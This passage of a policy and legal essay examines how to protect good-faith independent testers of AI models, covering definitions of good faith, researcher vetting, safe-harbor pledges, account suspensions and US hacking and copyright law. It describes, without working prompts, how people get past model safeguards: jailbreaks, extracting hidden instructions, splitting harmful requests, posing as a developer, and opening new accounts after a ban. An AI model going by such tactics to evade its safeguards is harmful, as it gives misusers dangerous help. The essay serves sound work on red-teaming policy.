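The condition about harm also has to change. A security researcher can often show that a system is vulnerable without taking any data, but Marija cannot show that a chatbot gives out poisoning recipes without obtaining one. The condition should depend on how she stores the recipe and what she publishes. Longpre and colleagues point out that generating certain images is illegal in some countries whatever the purpose, so a company's promise could not protect the tester from prosecution, however carefully she handled them.

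Anthropic's disclosure policy, which CyberScoop describes, is narrower. It defines good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove it exists. The policy concerns the security of information systems, so it probably would not cover Marija. If Anthropic did apply it to harmful answers, she would have to stop at her first recipe, knowing that the safeguards can fail in Maltese but not how often.

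The last condition, in the Justice Department's wording, is that research should make the technology or its users safer. But the people at risk from the image generator that Boucher tested were those whose photographs someone might upload, and many of them had presumably never used it. The Justice Department's wording leaves out non-users, as does HackerOne's. A judge might overlook the omission, but adding "or anyone else affected" would avoid a dispute over it.

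The Copyright Office has declined to extend its own definition in this way. Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption that would have let researchers get around technical locks on AI systems to study bias. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that in 2024 the Office acknowledged that such research is important but suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, found that the harms came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than from the law against breaking locks. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, would have supported an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Perlmutter's reasoning leaves open whether bias research is in good faith, but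 it suggests that changing copyright law would not solve a problem caused by companies' control over accounts.

### Five people who might qualify

Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, would fail the Justice Department's test, because an image generator that copies other people's work does not have a security flaw in the usual sense. He would be more likely to qualify under the version by Longpre and colleagues. A law limited to AI safety could reasonably leave him out, since he was studying copyright, but it would then not cover the best-documented case of a company banning someone for testing its model.

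A journalist who tests a chatbot seems to qualify as a good-faith researcher, since "investigation" is a fair description of her job, although a strict reading of "solely" would exclude her because she also wants a story. The timing of her article is a better reason for concern, because some readers will use a working jailbreak if she prints it before the company can fix it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She could also describe the flaw immediately and leave out the prompts.

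Suppose an OpenAI employee finds a way around Claude's safeguards, tells Anthropic and publishes the result. The Justice Department's conditions don't exclude competitors, and her work benefits Claude's users. If OpenAI also trains its next model on her transcripts, she probably loses protection, because HackerOne's examples of conduct that may not qualify include copying a system to build a competing product. Anthropic can see what she asked but not how OpenAI used the answers. Requiring competitors to publish their results would help a little, but a company could publish and still train on the data.

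A bug hunter can be paid and still act in good faith, or companies could not sensibly offer rewards. Reporting a flaw and then collecting the advertised reward is different from refusing to describe it until somebody pays, which HackerOne says may put a researcher outside its definition of good faith. Some cryptocurrency cases are harder. Crowell & Moring describe hackers who prove a flaw by transferring the money to themselves and then demand a bounty for its return. An AI tester has less to hold for ransom, but could still sell a jailbreak that works on every customer's chatbot for a good price.

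An anonymous hobbyist may behave better than any other researcher, reporting what he finds and asking for nothing in return. But the company has no way of knowing this, and it cannot easily hold him responsible if he lies. Whether he qualifies depends on whether the law judges researchers by their conduct or their identity.

### Judging conduct or checking identity

In *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), a paper about social media, Alex Abdo and colleagues at the Knight First Amendment Institute argue for examining researchers' conduct. They drafted a bill that would shield people from lawsuits and prosecution for collecting certain information, such as public posts, to inform the public. Researchers would have to take reasonable care to protect users' privacy and avoid materially burdening the platform. Anyone who met the conditions, whether a professor or a hobbyist, could claim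 protection.

Those who favor protecting projects rather than people with credentials give several reasons. Much useful research comes from people without formal qualifications, and "researcher" and especially "journalist" are hard to define. If a platform or the government decided who counted, it could keep out its critics. A narrow definition might also violate the First Amendment. A test based on the project would exclude people who seemed honest at first but later used the data for something else, which an identity check at the start could not do.

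The draft lets platforms put up technical barriers but protects researchers who get past them. This makes good faith easier to judge, because the research is usually over by the time of a lawsuit and a judge can look at all of it. A company deciding whether to suspend Marija on the third day can see only her 4,000 questions about poisons, not a finished paper.

In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to exempt public-interest research from its terms of service. Facebook considered the request for months and refused, saying it could not tell good-faith from bad-faith uses of the same tools. Abdo and colleagues reply that the law draws such distinctions elsewhere, for example by allowing medical researchers to use sensitive health records, sometimes without the patients' consent. But this example partly weakens their argument, because the law can distinguish good medical research from bad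 partly by having someone check it in advance. Researchers who want to use identifiable records without consent generally need a review board's approval first.

The main argument for vetting is that it gives the company information it cannot get from the prompts, while that information is still useful. An approved researcher can also plan a long study without worrying that a filter will end it. Vetting seems hard to avoid for models with fewer safeguards, because revoking a bad actor's access after he has his answer achieves little.

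Checking researchers' identities does not reveal their intentions, and a qualified toxicologist would know more than most people about how to poison someone. The developer also learns from vetting which accounts belong to testers, so a dishonest company could make its model behave better for those accounts. An independent body could reduce this problem by keeping a sealed list of researchers' accounts, which the company could consult only after it had flagged one of them.

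The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), recommends that developers promise not to sue outside safety researchers or restrict their accounts if the researchers act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. It separately suggests that developers might give "vetted" researchers models with fewer safeguards. It seems sensible to make researchers identify themselves if they want more access than the public gets, but not to require credentials just to keep an ordinary customer account. The guidance is voluntary, and it was still a draft as of August 2026, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*.

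### When research looks like misuse

The same guidance gives examples of why filters have trouble recognizing good faith. An attacker can ask for help with an "outreach email" meant to steal passwords, claim to be a developer who wants to fix the holes in his code, or split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute concludes that developers may not be able to fully prevent this without blocking some legitimate work. Monitoring an account for longer helps, but a legitimate security researcher's account may also look suspicious for months.

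For some subjects, hardly anyone except researchers has a legitimate reason to ask. The guidance's table of biological and chemical tasks, for example, includes getting around biosecurity controls such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The only legitimate application it lists for this is testing models or systems. A company could therefore refuse all such requests with little inconvenience to ordinary customers, and the only good-faith users it would block are testers.

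In cybersecurity, permission from the owner of the system under attack is sometimes a fairly objective sign of good faith. Connecticut has put this into law by defining a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond it, that damages data or a system. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recommends that other states copy this definition. That would help a researcher who uses Claude to test a bank with the bank's consent. But Claude's owner is Anthropic, and a law on independent testing has to settle whether a researcher testing Claude itself should need Anthropic's permission.

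### A worked example

Suppose that a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 200 belong to good-faith researchers and 1,000 to people trying to misuse the model. Researchers and misusers send similar requests, so a filter flags 90% of both. It also flags 0.1% of the other 998,800 accounts by mistake:

180 researchers + 900 misusers + 999 others = 2,079 accounts.

The filter wrongly flags only one ordinary customer in a thousand, but it flags nine out of ten researchers. The company might not notice this, because researchers make up less than 9% of the flagged accounts.

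Suppose the company suspends all 2,079 accounts and has people review them. If the reviewers reinstate 80% of the researchers and mistakenly reinstate 5% of the misusers, they restore 144 researchers and 45 misusers, or about three researchers for each misuser. That ratio is good if the misusers want to write spam but probably bad if they want to make nerve gas.

The result depends heavily on how often misusers fool the reviewers, because the flagged accounts include five times as many misusers as researchers. If more than 16% of misusers fooled the reviewers, the reviewers would restore more misusers' accounts than researchers' accounts. At half an hour per case, the review would take about 1,040 hours, or six months of one person's working time.

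The company could instead register researchers beforehand and promise not to suspend them. Suppose 120 of the 200 sign up, and the other 80 are hobbyists or people who distrust the company. Suppose also that five misusers persuade the company to register them.

| Policy | Researchers with access (of 200) | Misusers with access (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend every flagged account | 20 | 100 |
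| Suspend, then review | 164 | 145 |
| Register beforehand, no review | 128 | about 105 |
| Register beforehand and review | about 186 | about 149 |

On these numbers, registration lets in far fewer misusers than review but also helps fewer researchers, and using both restores access for most researchers. The table doesn't account for delay, and avoiding it is registration's biggest advantage. A registered researcher is never suspended, but one who is reinstated by reviewers after a month may have missed her deadline. All the inputs are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

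### Verified access today

OpenAI already checks the identity of some security researchers. It launched a program for this in February 2026, alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, because the company's safeguards were getting in the way of people who defend computer systems. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in fixing them or in exploiting them, so OpenAI prefers to know who is asking.

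Individuals can apply to OpenAI's cybersecurity program by verifying their identity, and companies can request access for a team. In April OpenAI added tiers for people who do more to prove that they are legitimate defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. TestingCatalog reports that the most permissive tier was at first open only to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

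The lower tier is fairly generous, since applicants only have to prove their identity, which is much easier than proving an academic position. But the program would do little for Marija, because it is for cybersecurity and people with trusted access must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, which now forbid unsolicited safety testing. A verified user may use the model to test somebody else's software with fewer interruptions, but she gets no general permission to test the model's own safeguards. Anthropic's verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences have a similar limitation.

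OpenAI has a network of outside red teamers who test its models by invitation. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects them from applicants, commissions the work and can choose who receives it, and that some members take part for only five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also takes applications for a separate program on AI safety and misuse. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers in 2024 had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of getting into its programs, and say that applicants without connections might never hear back.

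Higher tiers of access are likely to be hardest to get for people with no institution behind them. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* asks developers to write down what "vetted" means, so that such people can at least try to qualify. A workable standard might accept past reports of real flaws in place of an employer's letter. Beginners would still have no reports to show, and people who have to stay anonymous could not use theirs.

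### Who should decide

The company can judge good faith fastest and with the most information, since it holds the logs and knows what recent attacks looked like. But the research may also embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a security researcher was acting in good faith. Credentials may not protect a researcher when the company decides. Abdo and colleagues describe how Facebook suspended two New York University researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers and had refused to stop. The Knight Institute represented both, so it is hardly neutral, but nobody could seriously doubt that they were researchers.

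In its guidance for companies, HackerOne rejects giving the company sole discretion to decide whether research was in good faith. Under the guidance, the company and the researcher should try to agree and otherwise look to best practices, and the company may not withdraw protection retroactively. This works if both sides are reasonable, but HackerOne names nobody to settle the matter if they aren't. Best practices for AI testing are also still unsettled. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about basic questions such as when to notify the company and whether to publish their prompts.

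Universities and nonprofits could vouch for researchers instead. Under one proposal by Longpre and colleagues, each institution would get access keys from the developer, choose its own researchers and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for Meta's social media data. A nonprofit could even vouch for the hobbyist without giving his name to the company. But an institution that answers for misuse will tend to turn down risky projects, and Longpre and colleagues worry that companies would pick only a few partners and leave out their critics. In 2022, a working group on access to social media data favored having a single independent body vet researchers and review their proposals, according to Tech Policy Press' *Working Group Publishes New Draft Code for Researcher Access to Platform Data*. That would stop companies from choosing friendly partners, but a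 single body could also become slow or timid, and researchers would have nowhere else to apply.

A regulator is probably better at writing rules than at judging individual accounts. Abdo and colleagues propose that the US Federal Trade Commission define terms such as "reasonable measures" to protect privacy, and update the definitions as technology changes. EU law goes further and has regulators vet researchers who want data from large online platforms. A government that dislikes a line of research could then refuse to recognize the people doing it.

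Courts are more independent, so Abdo and colleagues give them the final decision. Under their bill, if a platform sued a researcher, she would have to show that her project met the conditions. They acknowledge that few researchers can risk litigation. If a platform suspended a researcher's account, a court would usually rule too late to save the study.

An independent appeals body could fill the gap. Longpre and colleagues suggest a similar process, with published criteria and outcomes and preferably outside reviewers. The company would still need the power to suspend people immediately, because it can't let someone keep asking how to make nerve gas until a hearing is held. But the law could require a ruling within, say, five working days, based on the company's logs and the researcher's plan. Either side could then go to court. If Marija won her appeal, she would lose a week of her study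 but could still collect the other 6,000 answers.

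## Safe harbors: protection from lawsuits and suspensions

A right to a quick appeal would need a new law. Most people trying to protect AI researchers have instead asked companies to promise safe harbors, which are easier to grant. Security researchers wanted these promises mainly because they feared lawsuits and prosecution. People who test AI models by prompting them probably face less legal risk than many of them think, and a company that promises not to sue can still ban them.

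### What a company could sue for

Suppose Marija spends a year at a university in Chicago, so American law clearly applies to her. The easiest claim to prove against her would be breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from bypassing their safeguards, she accepted those rules when she opened her account, and the logs record what she typed. But courts normally award a company only what the breach cost it. Marija paid for her queries, so the company's loss might be a few hours of staff time.

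A contract claim becomes frightening if the company also demands compensation for business it lost because a researcher published. X tried this in 2023, when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site and reported on hate speech there. X wanted tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. By the time of the dismissal, the center had needed lawyers for eight months, which most graduate students could not afford.

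The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is more alarming because violating it can be a crime. It forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access one has. A company can also sue under it, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His department's rules forbade this, but his login gave him access to the record. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain.

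Marija has a working account, and the company lets her send any text she likes. Like the sergeant, she breaks a rule about how she may use the system when she asks about poisons, so under *Van Buren* she is probably not hacking. She can't be certain, because the Court left open whether a written rule can make access unauthorized when no technical barrier blocks it.

Marija's position would be worse if the company banned her and she came back with a second account. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which had kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The court said that breaking a website's terms was not enough by itself to violate the law, but that continuing after Facebook had withdrawn permission was. So if Marija tried to finish her study after a ban, a weak hacking claim against her would become a plausible one.

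### Jailbreaks and copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of loss. If it counted each of Marija's 10,000 queries as a separate act, she would owe between $2 million and $25 million. Even a 1% chance of owing $2 million has an expected cost of $20,000, nearly fifty times what she paid for the queries.

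A researcher's actual risk of liability under section 1201 is probably low. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* examines three barriers that testers meet (logins, rate limits and safeguards) and concludes that the section probably does not cover the usual ways of getting past them.

A login is clearly an access control, and breaking through one could violate section 1201. But a banned researcher who opens another account has a valid password for it, and most federal district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. Boucher gave up testing an image generator partly because he feared a section 1201 claim. He was therefore probably safe from one, though he might still have been liable under Power Ventures.

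A measure counts as an access control only if it requires information, a process or a treatment before granting access, but a rate limit requires the user to stop sending information for a while. Programs that wait and try again are complying with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation includes sample code for them. Some testers instead spread their requests over several internet addresses. The Office thought this was probably not circumvention either, partly because a court had rejected a claim about blocked addresses, but it had little evidence about the practice.

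Companies build safeguards by filtering prompts and answers, adding hidden instructions to what the user types, and training the model to refuse. In the Office's view, none of these controls access in the legal sense, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through without any key or code. Marija's Maltese questions would go through the same system as a request for a soup recipe. It is also unclear what copyrighted work she would be accessing, since it is unsettled whether AI models can be copyrighted, and users of a hosted chatbot may never access the model itself.

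The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these decisions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. It argued that a prompt that gets a model to output its hidden instructions circumvents a technical measure, because the developer trained the model not to disclose them. Such a prompt is a better candidate for a violation than one that produces a poisoning recipe, because the hidden instructions are text that someone wrote.

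The table gives rough estimates for each law. None of them comes from a court ruling about AI testing.

| What the tester does | Breach of contract | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits and retries after reaching a rate limit | No | No | No |
| Asks forbidden questions from her own account | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Gets the model to reveal its hidden instructions | Usually | Unclear | Disputed |
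| Opens a new account after a ban | Usually | Possibly | Probably not |
| Breaks into the login system | Yes | Yes | Probably |

### OpenAI and the New York Times

OpenAI has described adversarial prompting in court as hacking. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and produced examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles. OpenAI replied in a February 2024 filing that the newspaper had paid someone to hack its products with deceptive prompts, over tens of thousands of attempts. The Times answered that it had merely used ChatGPT to look for evidence of copying.

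Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's hacking allegation as a sign that legal risks to researchers are real, but they overstate its role when they say OpenAI used it to try to get the lawsuit dismissed. OpenAI's arguments for dismissing parts of the case concerned other matters, such as time limits on copyright claims. The Copyright Office found the allegation vague and saw no clear link to section 1201. OpenAI was also defending itself against an opponent that wanted a great deal of money, so its choice of words doesn't show that it would sue an independent safety researcher.

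Still, sending thousands of deceptive prompts in breach of the terms of service is a fair description of red teaming. A researcher who reads that filing could reasonably want OpenAI to promise in writing not to call her a hacker too.

### The proposal of March 2024

Longpre and colleagues drafted such a statement for companies to adopt. The first four promises in the table form their legal safe harbor, and the rest form the technical one.

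| The company promises to | What this would do for Marija |
|---|---|
| Make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Removes the risk of owing millions for her queries |
| Treat her research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws | Removes the company's hacking claim and makes a prosecution harder |
| Waive terms that forbid the research, for that purpose only | Lets her jailbreak the model for her study but not to write spam |
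| Make it known that she acted in good faith if someone else sues | Helps her against, say, an author whose work the model copied |
| Make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize her account | Protects her from most suspensions, if the company tries hard |
| Not limit research because it may be against the company's interests | Stops the company from refusing her because of an embarrassing paper |
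| Run an access program with independent, transparent and timely review | Gives her a way in without knowing anyone at the company |
| Offer a transparent appeal against restrictions | Lets her contest a suspension |
| Reinstate accounts that it penalized for good-faith research | Returns her account, though not the time she lost |

The clause on authorization may be the most useful of the legal promises. Liability under the hacking law depends on whether the computer's owner allowed the access, so publishing that permission largely protects researchers from such claims, even those brought by a prosecutor. The paper's abstract refers to "indemnifying" research, but none of these clauses would make the company pay a researcher's legal costs.

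In return, researchers would test only the systems that the company's policy covers, report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. They would also have to leave other people's data alone. If a flaw exposed such data, they would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies.

This last duty makes sense for someone who has accidentally gained access to a hospital's database. It works badly for a study of how often a chatbot reveals private phone numbers, because the researcher would have to stop at the first number. Marija could continue after her first recipe, since a recipe isn't personal data.

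Longpre and colleagues would distinguish researchers from attackers by having universities and similar institutions approve researchers in advance, or by letting suspended users appeal. They suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot program through which AI companies already give researchers credits, could help choose the institutions.

An appendix combines the two:

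1. Marija registers her study, giving her name, API key, university, timetable and the forbidden topics she will ask about.
2. When a filter flags her account, the company looks for her registration. If it finds none, it can suspend her.
3. If she has registered, the company checks that her institution is a recognized one, that her questions match her plan, and that she has not broken the rules on disclosure, for example by publishing a flaw too early.
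4. If she passes but the company is still worried, it can suspend her anyway and contact her supervisor or institution to explain why.
5. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

This is much weaker than the promises in the table. A researcher could register, pass every check and still lose her account for a month, and a hobbyist with no institution would get nothing. But the authors present all this as a sketch and acknowledge that the effect on misuse needs more evidence.

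An open letter released with the paper asked AI companies for legal and technical protections for good-faith research, especially on closed models with millions of users, according to a post on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter. It also reports that some companies supported the idea, but that many legal teams were wary and several companies said they would change nothing until the government required it.

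### Why a promise not to sue does not stop a ban

A company can close Marija's account without going to court, but it needs a court to collect damages from her. Suing a researcher is slow and makes the company look bad, so a company that promises not to sue gives up an option it would rarely have used.

A waiver of terms would not fully protect Marija from suspension. A company can hardly ban her for breaking a rule it has waived, but companies do not always need a broken rule to ban someone. Anthropic, for example, can end the paid subscription of a consumer who has broken no rule. Even if Marija could prove that the company had no right to suspend her, she would have to bring the case herself, and she would lose the weeks before it was resolved.

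Longpre and colleagues make this point themselves and add that bans deter researchers more than people who intend harm. Someone who wants to make poison loses little if a company closes his account. A researcher also uses her account for other work, so she is more likely to avoid testing the weaknesses he is looking for.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI was the first company to act. Its safe harbor had covered only conventional security research, such as looking for ways into other people's accounts. In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the proposal and before the paper was published, it added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues rated this policy the closest of the seven companies' to a full legal safe harbor, though they found its scope ambiguous. The word "academic" presumably covers Marija but not a journalist.

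That promise is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's usage policies of November 2026, which forbid "unsolicited safety testing". Perhaps OpenAI regards a study that meets its safe harbor as solicited. A researcher who wrongly assumed this might still avoid a lawsuit, but she could easily lose her account, so she would be wise to ask OpenAI first.

Anthropic's and Meta's safe harbors covered only security research in 2024, and Anthropic's was still narrow in early 2026. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic expected researchers not to tell others about a flaw without notice from the company, although Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. A short delay is reasonable for a flaw that helps attackers, but there is less reason to delay a finding that doesn't, such as evidence that a chatbot treats women worse than men.

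HackerOne (2026) launched an AI safe harbor in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, give researchers limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support them if someone else sues over the authorized work. These commitments closely resemble the four legal promises of 2024, but the announcement includes nothing similar to the technical promises and does not mention account suspensions.

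Only HackerOne's customers can adopt the text, and those that do can display a banner on their HackerOne page to let researchers know. The announcement names no AI developer that had adopted it. It lists Anthropic among the customers that trust HackerOne, but a company can use HackerOne to manage reports of security flaws without accepting these terms.

The protection also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a hospital built a chatbot on Claude and adopted HackerOne's text, Marija could test the chatbot without fear of reprisal from the hospital. But Anthropic runs the underlying model, and if its filters flagged her questions, it could cut off the hospital's account.

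### Prosecutors and the Copyright Office

Governments could protect researchers without waiting for companies. The main American example is the Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers. The policy also generally tells prosecutors not to bring hacking charges against people merely for breaking the terms of service of a website open to the public. This less famous part may matter more for Marija, because it gives her some protection even if a harmful answer does not count as a security flaw.

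The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so states can still bring charges under their own laws and companies can still sue. It covers the hacking law but not, for example, laws against generating certain images. A later administration can rewrite it without Congress. HackerOne has pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, according to CyberScoop, and launched its own text partly because no such guidance had appeared.

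The Copyright Office considers exceptions to section 1201 every three years. In 2024 it refused one for AI research. It thought the research was probably lawful, but it refused because the people requesting the exception had not shown that section 1201 was hindering the research. Much of their evidence was about account bans, and the Office quoted their own paper's statement that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions".

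*Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks, was meant to include Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspension, so the researchers left Ernie out of their main study and ran only a small test on it. Unlike the anonymous reports about OpenAI and Anthropic, this is a published case of a named company's suspensions limiting a safety study of a language model. However, Baidu may not have known that they were researchers, and nothing suggests that copyright law stopped them from opening more accounts.

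Reid Southen opened more accounts after Midjourney banned him. Midjourney banned those too, but he finished his project, and the Copyright Office found no sign that the company had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. The Office also cited several studies that had tested ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard without any reported trouble.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration gave more weight to researchers' statements that they feared section 1201 as well as bans. It argued that the penalties for breaking a contract may be lower than those under section 1201, so a researcher might risk breaking a contract but not violating section 1201. This is a fair point, given the $2 million that Marija could theoretically owe. The Office wanted concrete examples of research abandoned because of section 1201. That standard is demanding because researchers rarely publish papers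 about studies they decided not to do.

However, the Copyright Office had a good reason not to grant a precautionary exemption. If it exempted some AI research from section 1201, a company could argue that all other testing is illegal. Suzy Wilson of the Office told IPWatchdog that the Office was not judging the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". A researcher with a lawyer could find that statement more useful than a narrow exemption, though the Office's opinion does not bind a court.

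The Register of Copyrights also said she would have hesitated even if section 1201 had applied. Earlier exceptions mostly covered things people had lawfully acquired, such as a DVD or a phone, but a hosted model runs on servers that researchers have no legal right to use. Heavy testing costs the owner money and might affect whether it can offer free or cheap services. This objection is much stronger against someone running thousands of queries on a free account than against Marija, who pays for hers. The Library of Congress (2024) adopted final rules based on the Register's recommendations, effective October 28, 2024.

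In the current round, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets December 7, 2026 as the deadline for supporters of new exceptions to submit evidence. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and final replies are due on March 22. The Office has sorted the requests into ten classes and intends to recommend renewing all but one of the current exceptions for October 2027 to October 2030. The one in doubt covers the repair of medical devices, so the exception for good-faith security research should be renewed. An exception for AI testing would not restore banned accounts, and its supporters would still need to supply the evidence that was missing in 2024, ideally from a named researcher who dropped a study because of section 1201.

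### Proposals to Congress

Congress could go further than the Copyright Office, which can make exceptions to only one law. In June 2024, Klyman and colleagues suggested extending two measures that Congress had passed or was considering. The first was a Defense Department program that pays people for finding flaws in AI models the department is building into its operations. Congress had required the program in the defense budget law for 2024, but only for security flaws, and Klyman and colleagues drafted language to add "unsafe model behaviors". This would have given some researchers both permission and money, but only for models the department uses.

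The second was the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a social media bill. They wanted its proposed safe harbor for people who study social media platforms to cover generative AI as well. This would be closer to what Marija needs, since she could rely on it without any company's consent. A safe harbor for people who collect public posts mostly has to stop lawsuits, but a version for AI would also have to deal with suspensions, because nobody can collect a chatbot's answers without access to it.

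They also wanted AI companies to share basic information about their systems with researchers. State AI laws contain no safe harbor for this research, and the EU's code of practice addresses retaliation only by companies that choose to sign it.

### Promises that companies can take back

The usual objection to voluntary safe harbors is that companies can withdraw them or read them narrowly. A company might keep its promise until a researcher finds something embarrassing, and then decide that she was not acting in good faith. Earlier promises are not encouraging. In July 2023, leading AI companies told the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, Klyman and colleagues, who are advocates, judged that few had done so. The pledge was vague enough that their judgment is open to dispute, but that vagueness is part of the problem with voluntary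 promises.

Supporters of voluntary promises can argue that they take effect faster than legal changes. OpenAI changed its policy before the proposal appeared in print. The request for a copyright exception began in 2023 and was refused in October 2024, and the current round cannot produce an exception before October 2027. Companies can also correct a clause that turns out badly, such as the duty to stop at the first leaked phone number, while a mistake in a statute may last for decades. Longpre and colleagues expect the meaning of good faith to change as models create new risks.

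A published promise also gives a researcher some legal protection. If OpenAI sued Marija for a study that its safe harbor plainly covered, she would have a strong defense. If OpenAI broke a promise not to suspend her, she would have to sue, and she would face the same difficulty that OpenAI has in suing her for breach of contract, because a breach is easy to prove but the financial loss is not. A court might give her back her unused credit, but it would struggle to put a value on the 6,000 answers she never received.

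Voluntary promises therefore protect researchers reasonably well from lawsuits, which were a fairly small threat to begin with, but poorly from suspensions. A law could require each frontier developer to publish a safe harbor with certain minimum terms, which a regulator could enforce. Letting companies work out the other details would keep some of the flexibility of voluntary promises. The minimum terms would have to protect against suspensions, because a company that could choose its own terms would probably promise only not to sue.

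## The duty to serve in telecoms and utilities

A law that stopped AI companies from closing researchers' accounts would limit the companies' freedom to choose their customers. Most businesses have this freedom, but inns, railways, telephone companies and electric utilities lost much of it long ago. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a similar duty to serve for companies that sell access to AI models. The proposal is meant to protect app developers, though, and may do little for safety researchers.

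### From inns to power companies

English courts have imposed a duty to serve on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century. An innkeeper with a vacant room could not turn away a traveller who was able to pay and behaved himself. Common carriers, businesses that offered to transport anyone's goods, had much the same duty. Congress banned unjust discrimination by railways in 1887, after some had given favored shippers secret discounts. In 1934 it used similar language for telephone and telegraph companies. Section 202(a) of the Communications Act forbids these companies to make "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in prices, practices or facilities for "like communication service", or to give anyone an undue preference.

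Gas, water and electric companies owe a duty to serve mostly under state law. Tennessee's highest court, for example, held in 1913 that a utility must serve all the inhabitants of its city alike unless it has "good and sufficient cause" to refuse.

Courts and legislatures have given several reasons for treating these businesses differently from ordinary ones. *Constitutional Law*, a commentary on utility shut-offs, describes two theories, that the business has a monopoly and that it follows a "public calling", meaning roughly that it offers its services to everyone. Innkeepers owed the duty under the second theory, since a town could have several inns. People also argue that customers cannot do without the service, or that the company owes the public something in return for privileges such as digging up the streets. All four reasons apply to an electric utility, so there is no need to decide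 which matters most. Some of them fit AI companies much better than others.

### Cutting off a customer

A company with a duty to serve can still charge for its service, set reasonable rules, and treat customers differently when it has a good reason, such as a factory being cheaper to supply than 500 houses. It can also disconnect people who don't pay. But if a Tennessee utility disconnects a customer who genuinely disputes her bill, it owes her damages if she turns out to be right.

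In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a utility has to do before it disconnects a customer. Willie and Mary Craft had moved into a former duplex with two sets of gas and electric meters, and the city's utility sent them two bills a month. They hired a contractor to combine the meters, but he did it badly and the second bill kept coming. The utility cut off their service five times. Mrs. Craft missed work to visit its offices, where nobody gave her a satisfactory explanation or told her who could fix the problem. The utility had handled 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973, but one of its officers admitted that it had never sent customers instructions for disputing one.

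The Court ruled for the Crafts by six votes to three. Before cutting off a customer, the utility had to tell her how to dispute the bill and let her make her case to an employee with the power to correct it. An informal meeting would be enough, and the utility could still disconnect her if the bill was right. The utility argued that customers could always sue, but the Court thought lawsuits were too slow and the sums in dispute usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The Court also worried about computer errors. It cited a case in which 16% of the complaints that New York's utility regulator investigated had led to adjustments in the customer's favor. The dissenting justices thought a homeowner did not need to be told how to complain about a bill.

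After a suspension, Marija would be in a similar position to Mrs. Craft. An automated system might have made a mistake, her financial loss would be too small to sue over, and she would need to reach somebody who could reinstate her account. However, the Court could impose these rules only because the city of Memphis owned the utility, and the constitutional right to due process restricts only governments. Anthropic is a private company, so a legislature would have to write the same procedure into a statute.

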